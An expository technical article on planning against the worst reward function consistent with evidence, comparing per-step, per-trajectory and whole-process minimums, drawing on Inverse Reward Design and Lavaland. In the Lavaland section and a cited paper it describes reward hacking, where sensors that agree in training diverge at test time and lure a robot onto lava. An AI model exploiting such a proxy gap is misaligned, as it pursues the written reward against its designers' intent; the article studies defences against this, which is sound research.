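# Planning for the worst reward that fits the evidence: minimum per step, per trajectory, or over the whole Markov decision process

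## Acting when several reward functions fit the evidence

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act by collecting rewards. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, and sometimes to each action as well, and the agent looks for the way of acting that collects the highest total. In practice, unlike in textbooks, somebody has to write the reward function down or infer it from how a person behaves, and either way more than one candidate usually fits the evidence. For example, a designer who tunes a robot's rewards on grass and dirt gives the robot no information about lava.

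One response is to plan for the worst reward function in the consistent reward set R, which contains every reward function that the evidence does not rule out. The agent chooses a maxmin policy, meaning one whose worst result across R is as high as possible. This is like planning against an adversary who picks the reward from R to hurt the agent.

This description doesn't specify when the adversary chooses the reward. The agent acts over many steps with chance outcomes, so the adversary could choose one reward before the agent starts, choose one after seeing the whole trajectory, or choose a new one at every step. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) let the adversary choose at each step or for each trajectory. In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) made it choose once for the whole Markov decision process, and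 hinted that the earlier paper was too pessimistic.

### States, policies and returns

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution p₀ over starting states, a reward function r(s,a), and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

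A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sorts policies by what they may depend on: the whole history of states and actions, the current state and the time, or the current state alone (a stationary policy). When the reward is known, there is always an optimal stationary policy that does not randomise. This is not guaranteed when the reward is uncertain, so a planner must also consider randomised policies.

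Running a policy produces a trajectory ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G(ξ; r) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

The value of a policy is its average return over everything chance might do:

J(π, r) = E_π[ G(ξ; r) ]

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, which amounts to setting γ = 1 and stopping the sum.

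Both papers also assume that the reward is linear in some features. Each state has a feature vector φ(s), for instance one entry per terrain type, and

r(s) = w·φ(s)

for some vector of weights w. Not knowing the reward then means not knowing w. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted feature totals it produces on average:

Ψ(π) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ], so that J(π, r) = w·Ψ(π)

Even in a very large MDP, a policy can be summarized by one number per feature when calculating its value.

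The occupancy measure does the same job without features. It counts, with discounting, how often a policy visits each state and action:

μ^π(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr_π(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), so that J(π, r) = Σ μ^π(s,a) r(s,a)

where the last sum runs over all states and actions. (Some authors multiply μ by 1−γ so that its entries add up to one.) Weighting each state's features by its occupancy and adding up gives back Ψ(π). Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. The flow out of a state has to match the flow in:

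Σₐ μ(s′,a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) μ(s,a)

As Grand-Clément shows, these constraints are also sufficient. Any non-negative table that satisfies them belongs to some stationary policy, which plays a in s with probability μ(s,a) divided by the total for s. So we can choose a policy by choosing a point in a polytope, and its value is linear in the point and in the reward. But μ is an average, so it does not record which visits happened on the same trajectory, and this matters when an adversary waits for the outcome before choosing the reward.

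### Where the consistent reward set comes from

The simplest way to describe the set of possible rewards is a list of linear inequalities on the weights, of the form c·w ≥ b. Huang and colleagues give the example of observing that a particular policy earns more, or less, than some threshold. A person's preference for one trajectory over another also gives a linear inequality, because the preferred trajectory must have at least as high a return under the true reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) catalogues how demonstrations and comparisons translate into sets of rewards. Combining several pieces of evidence means intersecting their sets, and the intersection can still be wide. In the paper's small driving example, the reward has only three unknown numbers, yet six pieces of feedback leave the difference in value between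 two policies anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The true difference is 0.39.

Often nobody can supply inequalities directly, but somebody can show what good behaviour looks like. Huang and colleagues assume an expert whose policy π_E falls at most ε short of optimal under the true reward. The consistent set then contains every w with

w·Ψ(π_E) ≥ w·Ψ(π) − ε for every policy π

That is a huge number of constraints, but testing a candidate w requires solving only one planning problem. We find the best policy for w, compare its value with the expert's, and reject w if the gap exceeds ε.

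They illustrate this with two routes and two basic rewards, w₁ and w₂. The expert takes the top route, which is worth 100 under w₁ and 70 under w₂, while the bottom route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards fit the expert's behavior, because the top route is best under w₁ and only 20 below the best under w₂. The maxmin agent therefore takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70. Apprenticeship learning, which requires the agent to do at least as well as the expert under every basic reward, would take the top route.

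The result depends heavily on the tolerance ε. Suppose the candidates are w₁, w₂ and their mixtures, and ε drops to 10. A mixture with share λ of w₁ leaves the expert 20 − 30λ short, so only mixtures with λ of at least one third remain, and the top route's guarantee rises to 80. At ε = 0 it reaches 90, equal to the bottom route's guarantee. An agent that trusts its expert completely has no reason to depart from the expert's policy, as long as it acts in the same environment.

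The method is especially useful when the environments differ. Several experts can work in different MDPs with shared features, and each expert has its own tolerance and adds constraints. Huang and colleagues test this on a pole-balancing task with an unfamiliar block on each side of the track, one blue and one yellow. An agent that has only seen an expert steer away from the blue block avoids both blocks. When it has also seen an expert travel past the yellow block, it moves further in that direction.

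*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) develops the same construction for demonstrators who are all imperfect, each with a declared level of suboptimality. It proves that adding demonstrators can only shrink the joint set. The guarantees assume that the declared levels are right, and I think they leave no margin for error. If a demonstrator is worse than declared, R can exclude the true reward, and then the agent's worst case no longer covers it.

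Demonstrations also don't fix the scale of the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that the set of rewards that explain an expert is unbounded, so the worst-case loss is infinite unless someone imposes a limit. Huang and colleagues keep every weight between −1 and 1. Some limit of this kind is necessary, but someone has to choose its shape because the demonstrations don't determine it.

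*Inverse Reward Design* starts from a different kind of evidence, the reward function that the designer wrote down. The robot does not take this proxy reward, with weights w̃, as the definition of its task. It takes it as an observation about what the designer wanted, made with a particular training environment M̃ in mind. The assumption is that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in training, as judged by the true weights w:

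P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp( β w·φ̃ )

Here φ̃ stands for the feature expectations of an agent that pursues the proxy in M̃, and β for how good the robot believes the designer to be. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp( β w·φ̃ ) / Z̃(w)

The normaliser Z̃(w) sums exp(β w·φ̃) over every proxy the designer could have written. Each term requires solving a separate planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the sum, using either a sample of proxies or a formula from learning by demonstration.

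In their test world, Lavaland, the training map has grass and dirt but no lava. The weight on lava doesn't affect behaviour there, so the proxy gives no information about it, and the posterior on that weight stays as wide as the prior. The robot then uses a sample of weights {wᵢ} from the posterior as R. Unlike Huang and colleagues' polytope, this sample may by chance omit a terrible but improbable reward. Drawing more weights can only make the worst case worse or leave it unchanged. Huang and colleagues call their approach "arguably more robust" because it needs no distribution over rewards.

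A stated reward can also yield a hard set of rewards without a posterior. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, admit every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. The correlation doesn't limit the reward where the reference policy never goes, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily low there, which is another form of the lava problem.

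### The worst case or the average

With R in hand, the maxmin rule in its general form is to maximise, over policies, the minimum over R. An agent with a posterior has an obvious alternative, which is to maximise the average value. The trouble is that value is linear in the reward. If reward rᵢ has probability pᵢ, then

Σᵢ pᵢ J(π, rᵢ) = J(π, Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ)

so averaging over rewards is the same as planning with the single mean reward. The spread drops out entirely. If the prior on lava's weight is symmetric around zero, the mean weight is zero, and the robot walks across lava as if it were blank floor.

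*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent knows the reward of every tile in a grid except one, whose prior has mean −1 and standard deviation 10. When the agent plans with the posterior mean, it takes the shortcut through the unknown tile, which has an estimated value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for going around. When it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's estimated value drops to 2.7 and the agent goes around.

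Not everyone takes this as a reason to prefer the worst case. In their paper on centroids, Lazzati and Metelli say that worst-case methods can be "overly conservative" and recommend the average as a compromise. But an average needs weights, and they also show that weighting every reward in a box equally, which looks like the natural choice, favours some policies over others. In their paper on robustness, they choose the worst case because they know only that the true reward lies in the set and have no distribution over it. I don't think the two positions contradict each other.

 

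The average suits an agent whose distribution deserves trust and whose mistakes are affordable. Lava fails on both counts.

### When the adversary moves

"Do well against the worst reward in R" can describe three objectives. Each formula takes a minimum over the rewards r in R, and the formulas differ only in where the minimum appears.

In the per-step minimum the adversary moves at every step. It sees the current state and action, picks the reward that makes them look worst, and is free to pick another one a step later:

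max_π E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ min_r r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

In the per-trajectory minimum the adversary waits until the trajectory is complete, chance included, and then picks one reward for all of it:

max_π E_π[ min_r Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

In the whole-process minimum the adversary moves before the first step. It knows the policy but not how chance will fall, and has to stand by one reward whatever happens:

max_π min_r E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

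Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the per-step and per-trajectory versions in an appendix. They write both for a single planned trajectory, without the expectation, and note that the per-step version is "more conservative" because the reward can change between steps. Huang and colleagues use the whole-process version, as do Liu and colleagues. Grand-Clément analyses the whole-process version in general and explicitly states the condition that the agent does not observe the rewards it collects, so it cannot work out midway which reward function the adversary chose.

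In one sentence of their review of earlier work, Huang and colleagues write that they apply a single reward function to the whole MDP, while the 2017 paper applies "(maybe too pessimistically)" a minimum per step or trajectory. They give no argument or measurement to support this criticism, and their gridworld experiment uses a different baseline, an agent with a random weight for the unknown terrain. They also group the per-step and per-trajectory minimums together, although the two can behave quite differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared their two versions and preferred the per-step one for reasons related to sampling.

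### Three routes

A small example shows how the three objectives differ. An agent must choose among three routes, and exactly two candidate rewards, r₁ and r₂, fit the evidence. Rewards are not discounted, and cells outside the table have zero reward.

| Route | Cell | Worth under r₁ | Worth under r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 10 | 0 |
| A | then y | 0 | 10 |
| B | first cell | 3 | 3 |
| B | second cell | 3 | 3 |
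| C | u, with probability ½ | 24 | 0 |
| C | v, with probability ½ | 0 | 24 |

On routes A and B, the agent always crosses both cells. On route C, it ends up in either u or v and cannot influence which.

In the notation above, the five features correspond, in order, to x, y, the two B cells together, u and v. The weights are (10, 0, 3, 24, 0) under r₁ and (0, 10, 3, 0, 24) under r₂. The feature expectations are (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) for route A, (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) for route B and (0, 0, 0, ½, ½) for route C. No single run of route C matches its feature expectations, because no run contains half a visit to u.

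An agent that averaged r₁ and r₂ with equal weight would value A at 10, B at 6 and C at 12, so it would take C. It would be indifferent between C and a route that ends in a cell worth 12 under both rewards.

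## Taking the worst reward at each step

The per-step minimum is the easiest of the three objectives to solve, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues settled on it for their robot. With their sample of weight vectors w₁, …, w_N as R, they look for the trajectory

ξ* = argmax_ξ Σ_{s in ξ} minᵢ wᵢ·φ(s)

The minimum sits inside the sum. For any one state it depends only on that state's features and on the sample, and neither of these changes while the robot moves. The robot can therefore work out the minimum for every state beforehand and store the results as a new reward function:

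r_min(s) = minᵢ wᵢ·φ(s)

What remains is an ordinary MDP with a known reward. The adversary has disappeared from the problem, and any standard planning method will solve it. Value iteration, for instance, keeps an estimate V(s) of the best return available from each state and repeats the update

V(s) ← r_min(s) + γ maxₐ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

With a discount factor γ below 1, each sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With a fixed number of steps, as in the 2017 paper, the agent runs the same update backwards from the last step. The reward uncertainty adds almost no computation, only N dot products per state. Randomising over actions doesn't help, and the same policy is optimal from every starting state, which matters when the agent replans.

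Suppose each cell has exactly one terrain, and three sampled weight vectors give dirt, grass and lava the values (−1, −2, 5), (−1, −4, 2) and (−1, −3, −6). Under r_min the values are −1, −4 and −6, so the agent stays on dirt wherever it can. The −4 for grass comes from the second sample and the −6 for lava from the third, and no single sample contains both.

### An adversary who keeps changing the reward

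It may seem odd that a single fixed function r_min captures an adversary who picks afresh at every step. The reason is that the reward has no influence on where the agent goes next. The transition probabilities are known, and the agent doesn't observe its rewards, so it can't react to them. A pick at step t changes the number for step t and nothing else. The adversary's best pick is the lowest number available for the current state and action, and that number is the same on the agent's fifth visit as on its first. For any policy, even one that remembers the whole history,

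min E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ r_min(sₜ, aₜ) ] = J(π, r_min)

where the minimum on the left is over every way of choosing rₜ from R after seeing sₜ and aₜ, and r_min(s,a) is the lowest value that any reward in R gives to a in s.

The same holds when the transition probabilities are uncertain, but the proof is longer because a transition that looks harmless now can put the agent in a worse position later. Grand-Clément proves it by treating the adversary's task as a separate MDP, whose states are the agent's state-action pairs and whose actions are the transition probabilities the adversary is allowed to pick. An ordinary MDP has a stationary optimal policy, so the adversary can pick transition probabilities once for each pair and keep them forever.

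### The rectangular hull

A reward set is rectangular if the reward at one state can be chosen independently of the rewards at the others. Equivalently, copying one reward in the set at some states and another at the rest always gives a reward that is also in the set. A set defined by a separate interval for each state is rectangular, but a set containing only two rewards that differ at more than one state is not, because it leaves out the combinations of the two.

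Every reward set R has a rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The hull consists of every reward function that gives each state a value that some reward in R gives that state. The per-step minimum depends only on these values, so it is the same for R as for its hull, and r_min itself belongs to the hull. An agent that takes the minimum over R at each step is therefore solving the whole-process problem for the hull, which can include rewards that its evidence rules out.

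A planner can end up in this position without meaning to. Suppose someone wants the whole-process minimum over R and reaches for the usual tool, an update like value iteration with a minimum written into it. For a fixed policy π the update is

(Tv)(s) = min_r Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]

Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, prove that repeating this update gives the worst-case value over the hull of R. The proof is short:

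- The update at state s uses a reward only through its values at s.
- R and its hull offer exactly the same values at s, because that is how the hull is built. The update for R and the update for the hull are therefore the same function.
- The update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two value estimates closer together by a factor of γ, so it has only one fixed point.
- For the hull, that fixed point is the true worst-case value, because the worst choices at the different states fit together into a single reward function in the hull.

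For R itself, the worst choices at different states may not combine into a reward in R. When they don't, the algorithm still converges and returns a policy without any warning, but the guaranteed value it reports is too low. The same result holds when the update also optimises the policy.

In the running example, the agent's evidence establishes that cells x and y are worth 10 together, but the per-step minimum discards this information. The pair is worth (10, 0) under r₁ and (0, 10) under r₂. Each cell can be worth 0 or 10, so the hull also contains (10, 10) and (0, 0). The adversary uses (0, 0), which neither candidate assigns. Adding mixtures of r₁ and r₂ to the set doesn't change this. Every mixture keeps the total at 10, but the hull of the mixtures is the whole square from 0 to 10 in both directions, which still includes (0, 0).

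An agent that assumes the worst reward at each step benefits from evidence about total reward only if that evidence raises the lowest possible reward of some single state. Suppose the agent knows at first only that x and y are each worth between 0 and 10. Then somebody prefers a trajectory through both cells to one worth 10, so r(x) + r(y) must be at least 10. This rules out half of the square of possible rewards, including (0, 0). But x can still be worth 0 if y is worth 10, and y can still be worth 0 if x is worth 10. The hull is therefore the full square again, and the agent behaves exactly as it did before. This seems like a serious handicap when most of the evidence consists of comparisons and demonstrations, which constrain sums over many states.

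The gap between a set and its hull grows with the number of states. If two candidates differ at 20 states, the hull contains 2²⁰ reward functions, just over a million. Or suppose R contains every reward function on n states within Euclidean distance α of a best guess. The hull then includes reward functions at distance α√n, which is 10α for 100 states.

Rectangular sets became standard for problems with uncertain transition probabilities. When the uncertainty set has no special structure, even approximating a policy's worst-case cost is NP-hard, as *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) recounts, and rectangularity is the usual way to make the computation feasible. This reason is much weaker when the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain, because a policy's value is linear in the reward. Gadot and colleagues say that only computational concerns motivate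 assuming rectangularity, and they solve the problem without it.

### Independence across states, or across states and actions

Rectangularity has two versions. In the one that Gadot and colleagues use for their hull, the adversary chooses separately for each state, but it chooses the rewards of all the actions in that state together, before it sees which action the agent takes. In the per-step formula, the adversary sees the action first, so it can choose separately for each pair of state and action.

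An example from Grand-Clément with one state and two actions shows the difference. One candidate reward function gives a reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other candidate does the reverse. With only one state, the set is already rectangular across states. An agent that flips a fair coin at every step earns ½ per step on average, whichever candidate the adversary picks. If the adversary sees the result of the flip before it picks, the agent earns nothing.

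Randomising can therefore help against an adversary who sees only the state, and the agent has to solve a small game at each state to find the best mixture of actions. If the adversary also sees the action, randomising is useless, so the agent computes a worst-case value for each action and takes the action with the highest.

The two versions are the same when the reward depends only on the state, as it does in the 2017 paper and in the three routes.

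### The three routes

In the running example, r_min is 0 at x, y, u and v because each is worth 0 under one of the two candidates. It is 3 at each cell on route B.

| Route | Value with the minimum at each step |
|---|---|
| A | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| B | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| C | ½ · 0 + ½ · 0 = 0 |

The agent takes route B and gets 6, although route A would have given it 10 under either r₁ or r₂. B is not better than A under any reward in R or any mixture of those rewards. The choice is hard to defend as caution, since it doesn't protect the agent against anything that its evidence allows. This case could serve as an example for Huang and colleagues' remark that the earlier method may be too pessimistic.

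By contrast, a single run of route C gives a reward of 24 or 0 with equal probability under either candidate, so an agent that rejects C avoids a real chance of getting nothing.

The agent rejects route A because the adversary can switch rewards between steps, and route C because the adversary sees where chance has put the agent before it picks. For uncertain transitions, Grand-Clément also considers an adversary who may switch at every step but must commit before the next state is known. The same idea carries over to rewards. Route A involves no chance, so this adversary picks r₂ for x and r₁ for y, and the route is still worth 0. On route C it must choose before it knows whether the agent will land in u or v, and either choice gives an expected reward of 12. The agent would therefore take C against this weaker adversary.

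### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still preferred the per-step minimum, partly for convenience. The worst case for a whole trajectory doesn't split into a sum over states, so the trajectory-wide problem is no longer an ordinary MDP. They also compared the two versions in an experiment, and the per-step version did better.

The experiment took place in Lavaland, a gridworld in which a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The true goal is to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The maps are random, but neighbouring cells tend to have the same terrain.

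There were four variants, which differ in what the robot can observe:

- **Side effects.** The robot has one indicator for each terrain, including lava, but the designer never thought about the lava weight.
- **Reward hacking.** Two sensors each report grass, dirt or target. They always agree in training. At test time, lava looks like grass to the first sensor and like a target to the second.
- **Raw observations.** The robot sees 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target.
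- **Classifier features.** The designer first trains a classifier to recognise the three familiar terrains and then puts rewards on its output.

In the reward-hacking variant, the per-step minimum keeps some connections between weights. Because the sensors agree in training, behaviour there depends only on the sum of the two weights for each terrain. Suppose the two target weights add up to 10, the two grass weights add up to −2, and each weight can lie anywhere between zero and its total. A cell that both sensors read as a target is then worth 10 under every candidate. A lava cell gets the first sensor's grass weight plus the second sensor's target weight, which can be anything from −2 to 10, so r_min gives it −2. The robot therefore heads for the target on which the sensors agree. Because it minimises over whole weight vectors within each cell, the two target weights still have to add up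 to 10. A robot that took the lowest value of each weight separately would value the agreed target at 0.

Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran an internal comparison to choose a planning method, using the side-effects and reward-hacking variants. The comparison was full factorial, so it covered every combination of the options. Whether they took the minimum per step or over the whole trajectory had the largest effect, and they found the per-step version "substantially more robust". The choice of zero point also made a substantial difference.

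The main experiment measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava. A robot that took the designer's reward literally touched lava more often than one that treated the reward as evidence and planned for the worst case. The classifier variant was the hardest for every method. In that variant, the robot classifies each cell before evaluating it, so it has a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for a target.

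This measure favours caution. The unfamiliar terrain in Lavaland is always bad, so a robot that avoids it gets a perfect score, even if it takes long detours or gives up on a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot would also avoid something good that it had never seen, such as "a giant pot of gold". If half of the unfamiliar terrains had been gold, the per-step minimum might have looked much worse.

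The robot plans a single trajectory as if nothing were random, so the comparison can't distinguish an adversary who picks one reward after seeing the trajectory from one who picks it before the first step.

### How many samples it takes to find the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that their result comes from planning with a limited number of samples. Taking the minimum at each step works if, for each terrain, at least one sample marks it as bad, while taking the minimum over a trajectory requires a single sample that marks every terrain as bad.

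The effect can be large. Suppose there are five unknown terrains and ten samples, and each sample has an independent chance of ½ of marking each terrain as bad. The probability that at least one sample marks a given terrain as bad is 1 − (½)¹⁰, or about 0.999. For all five terrains, it is

(1 − (½)¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.995

A single sample is bad for all five terrains with probability (½)⁵ = 1/32. The probability that at least one of the ten samples is like this is only

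1 − (31/32)¹⁰ ≈ 0.27

To get from 0.27 to 0.995, the trajectory-wide planner would need 168 samples instead of ten. The gap depends strongly on how many unknown terrains there are, as these figures for ten samples show:

| Unknown terrains | Worst case found, minimum per step | Worst case found in a single sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.944 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.737 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.272 |
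| 10 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

Only the number of unknown terrains on the route the robot is considering matters here, since the others don't affect the route's value. With only one, there is no difference. In the side-effects variant, lava is the only terrain missing from training, so the explanation works there only if the weights on the familiar terrains also vary between samples. They probably do, because many different weightings lead to the same behaviour in training. Still, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer the explanation as a hypothesis. One could test it by increasing the number of samples and seeing whether the gap closes.

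If the explanation is right, it is an argument about small samples and doesn't show that the per-step minimum is the better objective. Consider a route that crosses lava and ice, whose rewards are both unknown. One sample gives lava −5 and ice +5, and the other gives the reverse. The total is 0 under both samples, so the trajectory-wide planner treats the route as harmless. The per-step planner combines the two bad values and gets −10. Whether it is right to combine them depends on the posterior. If the agent's beliefs about lava and ice are independent, the posterior also contains rewards under which both are bad. The samples missed these rewards, and the rectangular hull restores them. If instead the evidence implies that one must be good whenever the other is bad, the per-step planner is using a reward that can't be true, as it did with cells x and y.

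The two samples look the same in both cases, so an agent can't tell from them whether to recombine the values. It has to look at where the posterior came from.

When the beliefs are independent, more samples would fix the problem without changing the objective, because the trajectory-wide planner would eventually draw a reward that is bad everywhere and then be just as cautious. A planner that represents R as a list of linear inequalities, as in Huang and colleagues' work, doesn't have this sampling problem.

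### Later tests

Lavaland was a small experiment in 2017, and later work has mostly tested the per-step minimum, or something close to it, against other methods. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) used a 12 × 12 gridworld with walls and several goals. The agent asks which of several reward functions works best in a given environment, updates its posterior from simulated human answers, and must act safely in the meantime. The paper compared four ways of giving each state a cautious reward: the minimum over 10 samples, the minimum over 100 samples, the mean minus the variance, and the mean minus 100 times the variance.

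The planner that used the mean minus the variance had the best combination of low regret (the shortfall from an agent that knows the true reward) and low variance of the return across the posterior, and it reached optimal behaviour fastest. Unlike the Lavaland measure, this experiment measured how much reward the agent lost by being cautious. While the agent was still unsure of the reward, even this planner took very safe routes that earned much less. Liampas describes a failure called "blindness to success", in which the agent ignores its goal and stays in states that it considers safe. In one example environment, the planner that used the minimum over 100 samples stayed close to its starting point.

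All four rules assign a fixed number to each state, so this test compared how much to lower the reward of an uncertain state, not when the adversary moves. But it does raise a problem for the per-step minimum. Drawing more samples represents the posterior more accurately, but it also makes the agent more pessimistic. If a state's reward is normally distributed, the lowest of 10 samples is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is about 2.5 below.

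Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, limit this timidity with a threshold. They compute a posterior over terrain weights from demonstrations and measure how uncertain each weight is. Terrains whose uncertainty is above the threshold get the lowest weight, and the others get their mean. The robot therefore has a single set of weights before it is deployed. Ellis and colleagues contrast this with the 2017 method, which they say needs to plan with several reward functions at runtime. However, with one indicator per terrain and a fixed sample, the per-step minimum also reduces to a single set of weights. They tested their method on a simulated ground robot in a 3-D village with grass, asphalt and mud. The robot avoided the dangerous terrain completely in two of three scenarios, and in all three it spent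 less of its route there than the related methods did. They didn't compare their method with a minimum over whole trajectories.

Another less extreme option is to average over the worst part of the posterior, say the worst 5%, instead of taking the minimum. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) applies a mix of this tail average and the ordinary average to the value of the whole policy, and reports better overall performance than an existing maxmin method. It leaves inverse reward design to future work, so its result isn't evidence for or against the per-step minimum.

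Gadot and colleagues ran the most direct later test. They gave the agent a best guess of the reward and the true transition probabilities. At test time, they drew the true reward from a normal distribution around the guess, with correlations between its entries that the agent didn't know about. They trained one policy against every reward function within Euclidean distance α of the guess, and a second against a set that allows a distance of α at each state separately. The second set is exactly the rectangular hull of the first, in the version where the adversary chooses state by state. The experiment therefore compares taking the minimum over the whole process with taking it after replacing the set with its hull.

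They drew 1,000 rewards, measured the average return over the worst 5% of them, and repeated this for different values of α. The policy trained against the original set depended less on getting α right. It also had better worst outcomes than the policy trained against the hull, even though the hull's extra pessimism was supposed to guard against bad cases.

This is the opposite of the Lavaland result, but the settings differ in two relevant ways. Gadot and colleagues had an exact description of their reward set, so they didn't need the hull to compensate for a small sample of rewards, as the Lavaland robot did. Their true rewards were also correlated across states, and the hull ignores those correlations. In Lavaland, nothing in training tied the value of lava to the value of anything else.

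## Taking the worst reward for each trajectory

The per-step adversary can switch rewards between one cell and the next. In the other version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote down, it has to pick one reward for the whole trajectory. With φ(ξ) for the feature totals along a trajectory ξ, and the sampled weights w₁, …, w_N as R, the robot looks for

ξ* = argmax_ξ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

This formula assumes that the robot can choose its trajectory outright. In a world with chance it can only choose a policy, so it maximises the average of the worst returns:

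max_π E_π[ min_r G(ξ; r) ]

In the running example, four runs are possible:

| Run | Return under r₁ | Return under r₂ | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C, ending in u | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| C, ending in v | 0 | 24 | 0 |

Route C is worth 0 because both of its possible runs are, so the agent takes route A and gets 10.

The per-step planner could not use the evidence that x and y are worth at least 10 together. Here that evidence guarantees 10 for route A. But evidence about a sum only helps if a single run collects the whole sum. Under both candidates, u and v are worth 24 together, but the agent can't use this because no run visits both.

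### Why the reward no longer splits into steps

How much a cell adds to the worst return depends on what the agent has already collected. On route A, the agent reaches y with 10 under r₁ and 0 under r₂, so y raises the worst return from 0 to 10. If the agent goes directly to y, the worst return stays at 0, so no fixed number for y is right in both cases.

When the environment is random, the best action can depend on the past as well as the current state. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a small example. An agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and reaches the same state either way. It can then choose another (4, 0) or (0, 4). If we read each pair as the rewards under r₁ and r₂, the agent should choose the pair it doesn't have yet, which makes its worst return always 4. A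 policy that looks only at the current state picks the pair the agent already has half the time, so its worst return averages 2.

An agent that flips a fair coin at the junction has the same occupancy measure as the one that remembers, because both choose each pair half the time. So no calculation that uses only the occupancy measure can distinguish a policy worth 4 from a policy worth 2.

The best action can also depend on past rewards when objectives are combined in other ways. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when an agent sorts its returns from lowest to highest and weights them by rank, the best action at a state can reverse depending on the rewards collected so far. Putting all the weight on the lowest return gives the minimum. The loss from ignoring past rewards can also grow with the number of objectives. In an example from *Welfare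 and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which scores n objectives by a measure called Nash social welfare, a stationary policy gets at most 1/n of what a policy with memory gets.

### Adding the returns so far to the state

The agent doesn't need to remember everything. It is enough to keep a running total zₜ with one entry per candidate reward:

zₜ(r) = Σ_{k<t} γᵏ r(s_k, a_k)

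Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, describe a construction that turns this into an ordinary MDP. The new state is the triple (s, z, t), and the reward for a step is the amount by which that step changes the worst total. For the minimum, with discounting included, this is

ρ(s, z, t, a) = min_r [ z(r) + γᵗ r(s,a) ] − min_r z(r)

Adding these up along a trajectory cancels everything except the last term, min_r G(ξ; r). The discount is already included in z, so the agent maximises the undiscounted sum of ρ. On route A, the first step takes z from (0, 0) to (10, 0), so ρ is 0. The second takes z to (10, 10), so ρ is 10. Some earlier methods gave the whole reward at the end of the trajectory instead. The total is the same, but rewarding each step gives a learning agent feedback earlier.

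The new state space can be very large. Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and a run has 20 steps without discounting. Each return then takes one of 201 values, so two candidates allow up to 40,401 vectors z for every original state, and ten candidates allow up to about 10²³. With discounting or fractional rewards, z can take a continuum of values. Tracking z is still much better than storing the complete history, whose complexity *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) gives as O((|S|+|A|)ᴴ) for H steps. On a 12 × 12 grid with four actions and 20 steps, (|S|+|A|)ᴴ is about 10⁴³.

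Two shortcuts make the problem smaller. The first is to track only the differences between the entries of z. Adding the same amount to every entry raises the final minimum by that amount whatever the agent does, so it doesn't change what the agent should do next. With two candidates, the agent therefore tracks one number instead of two, and in the example above that number has at most 401 values.

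The second shortcut is to store feature totals instead of z. If the reward is linear in a few features, their totals so far determine the return so far under every candidate. In a version of Lavaland with one indicator for each of four terrains, a robot that has visited 20 cells can have only 1,771 combinations of terrain counts. This number stays the same whether R contains ten sampled weight vectors, ten thousand, or a whole polytope like the one Huang and colleagues use. The shortcut doesn't help when the robot sees 50 continuous numbers per cell.

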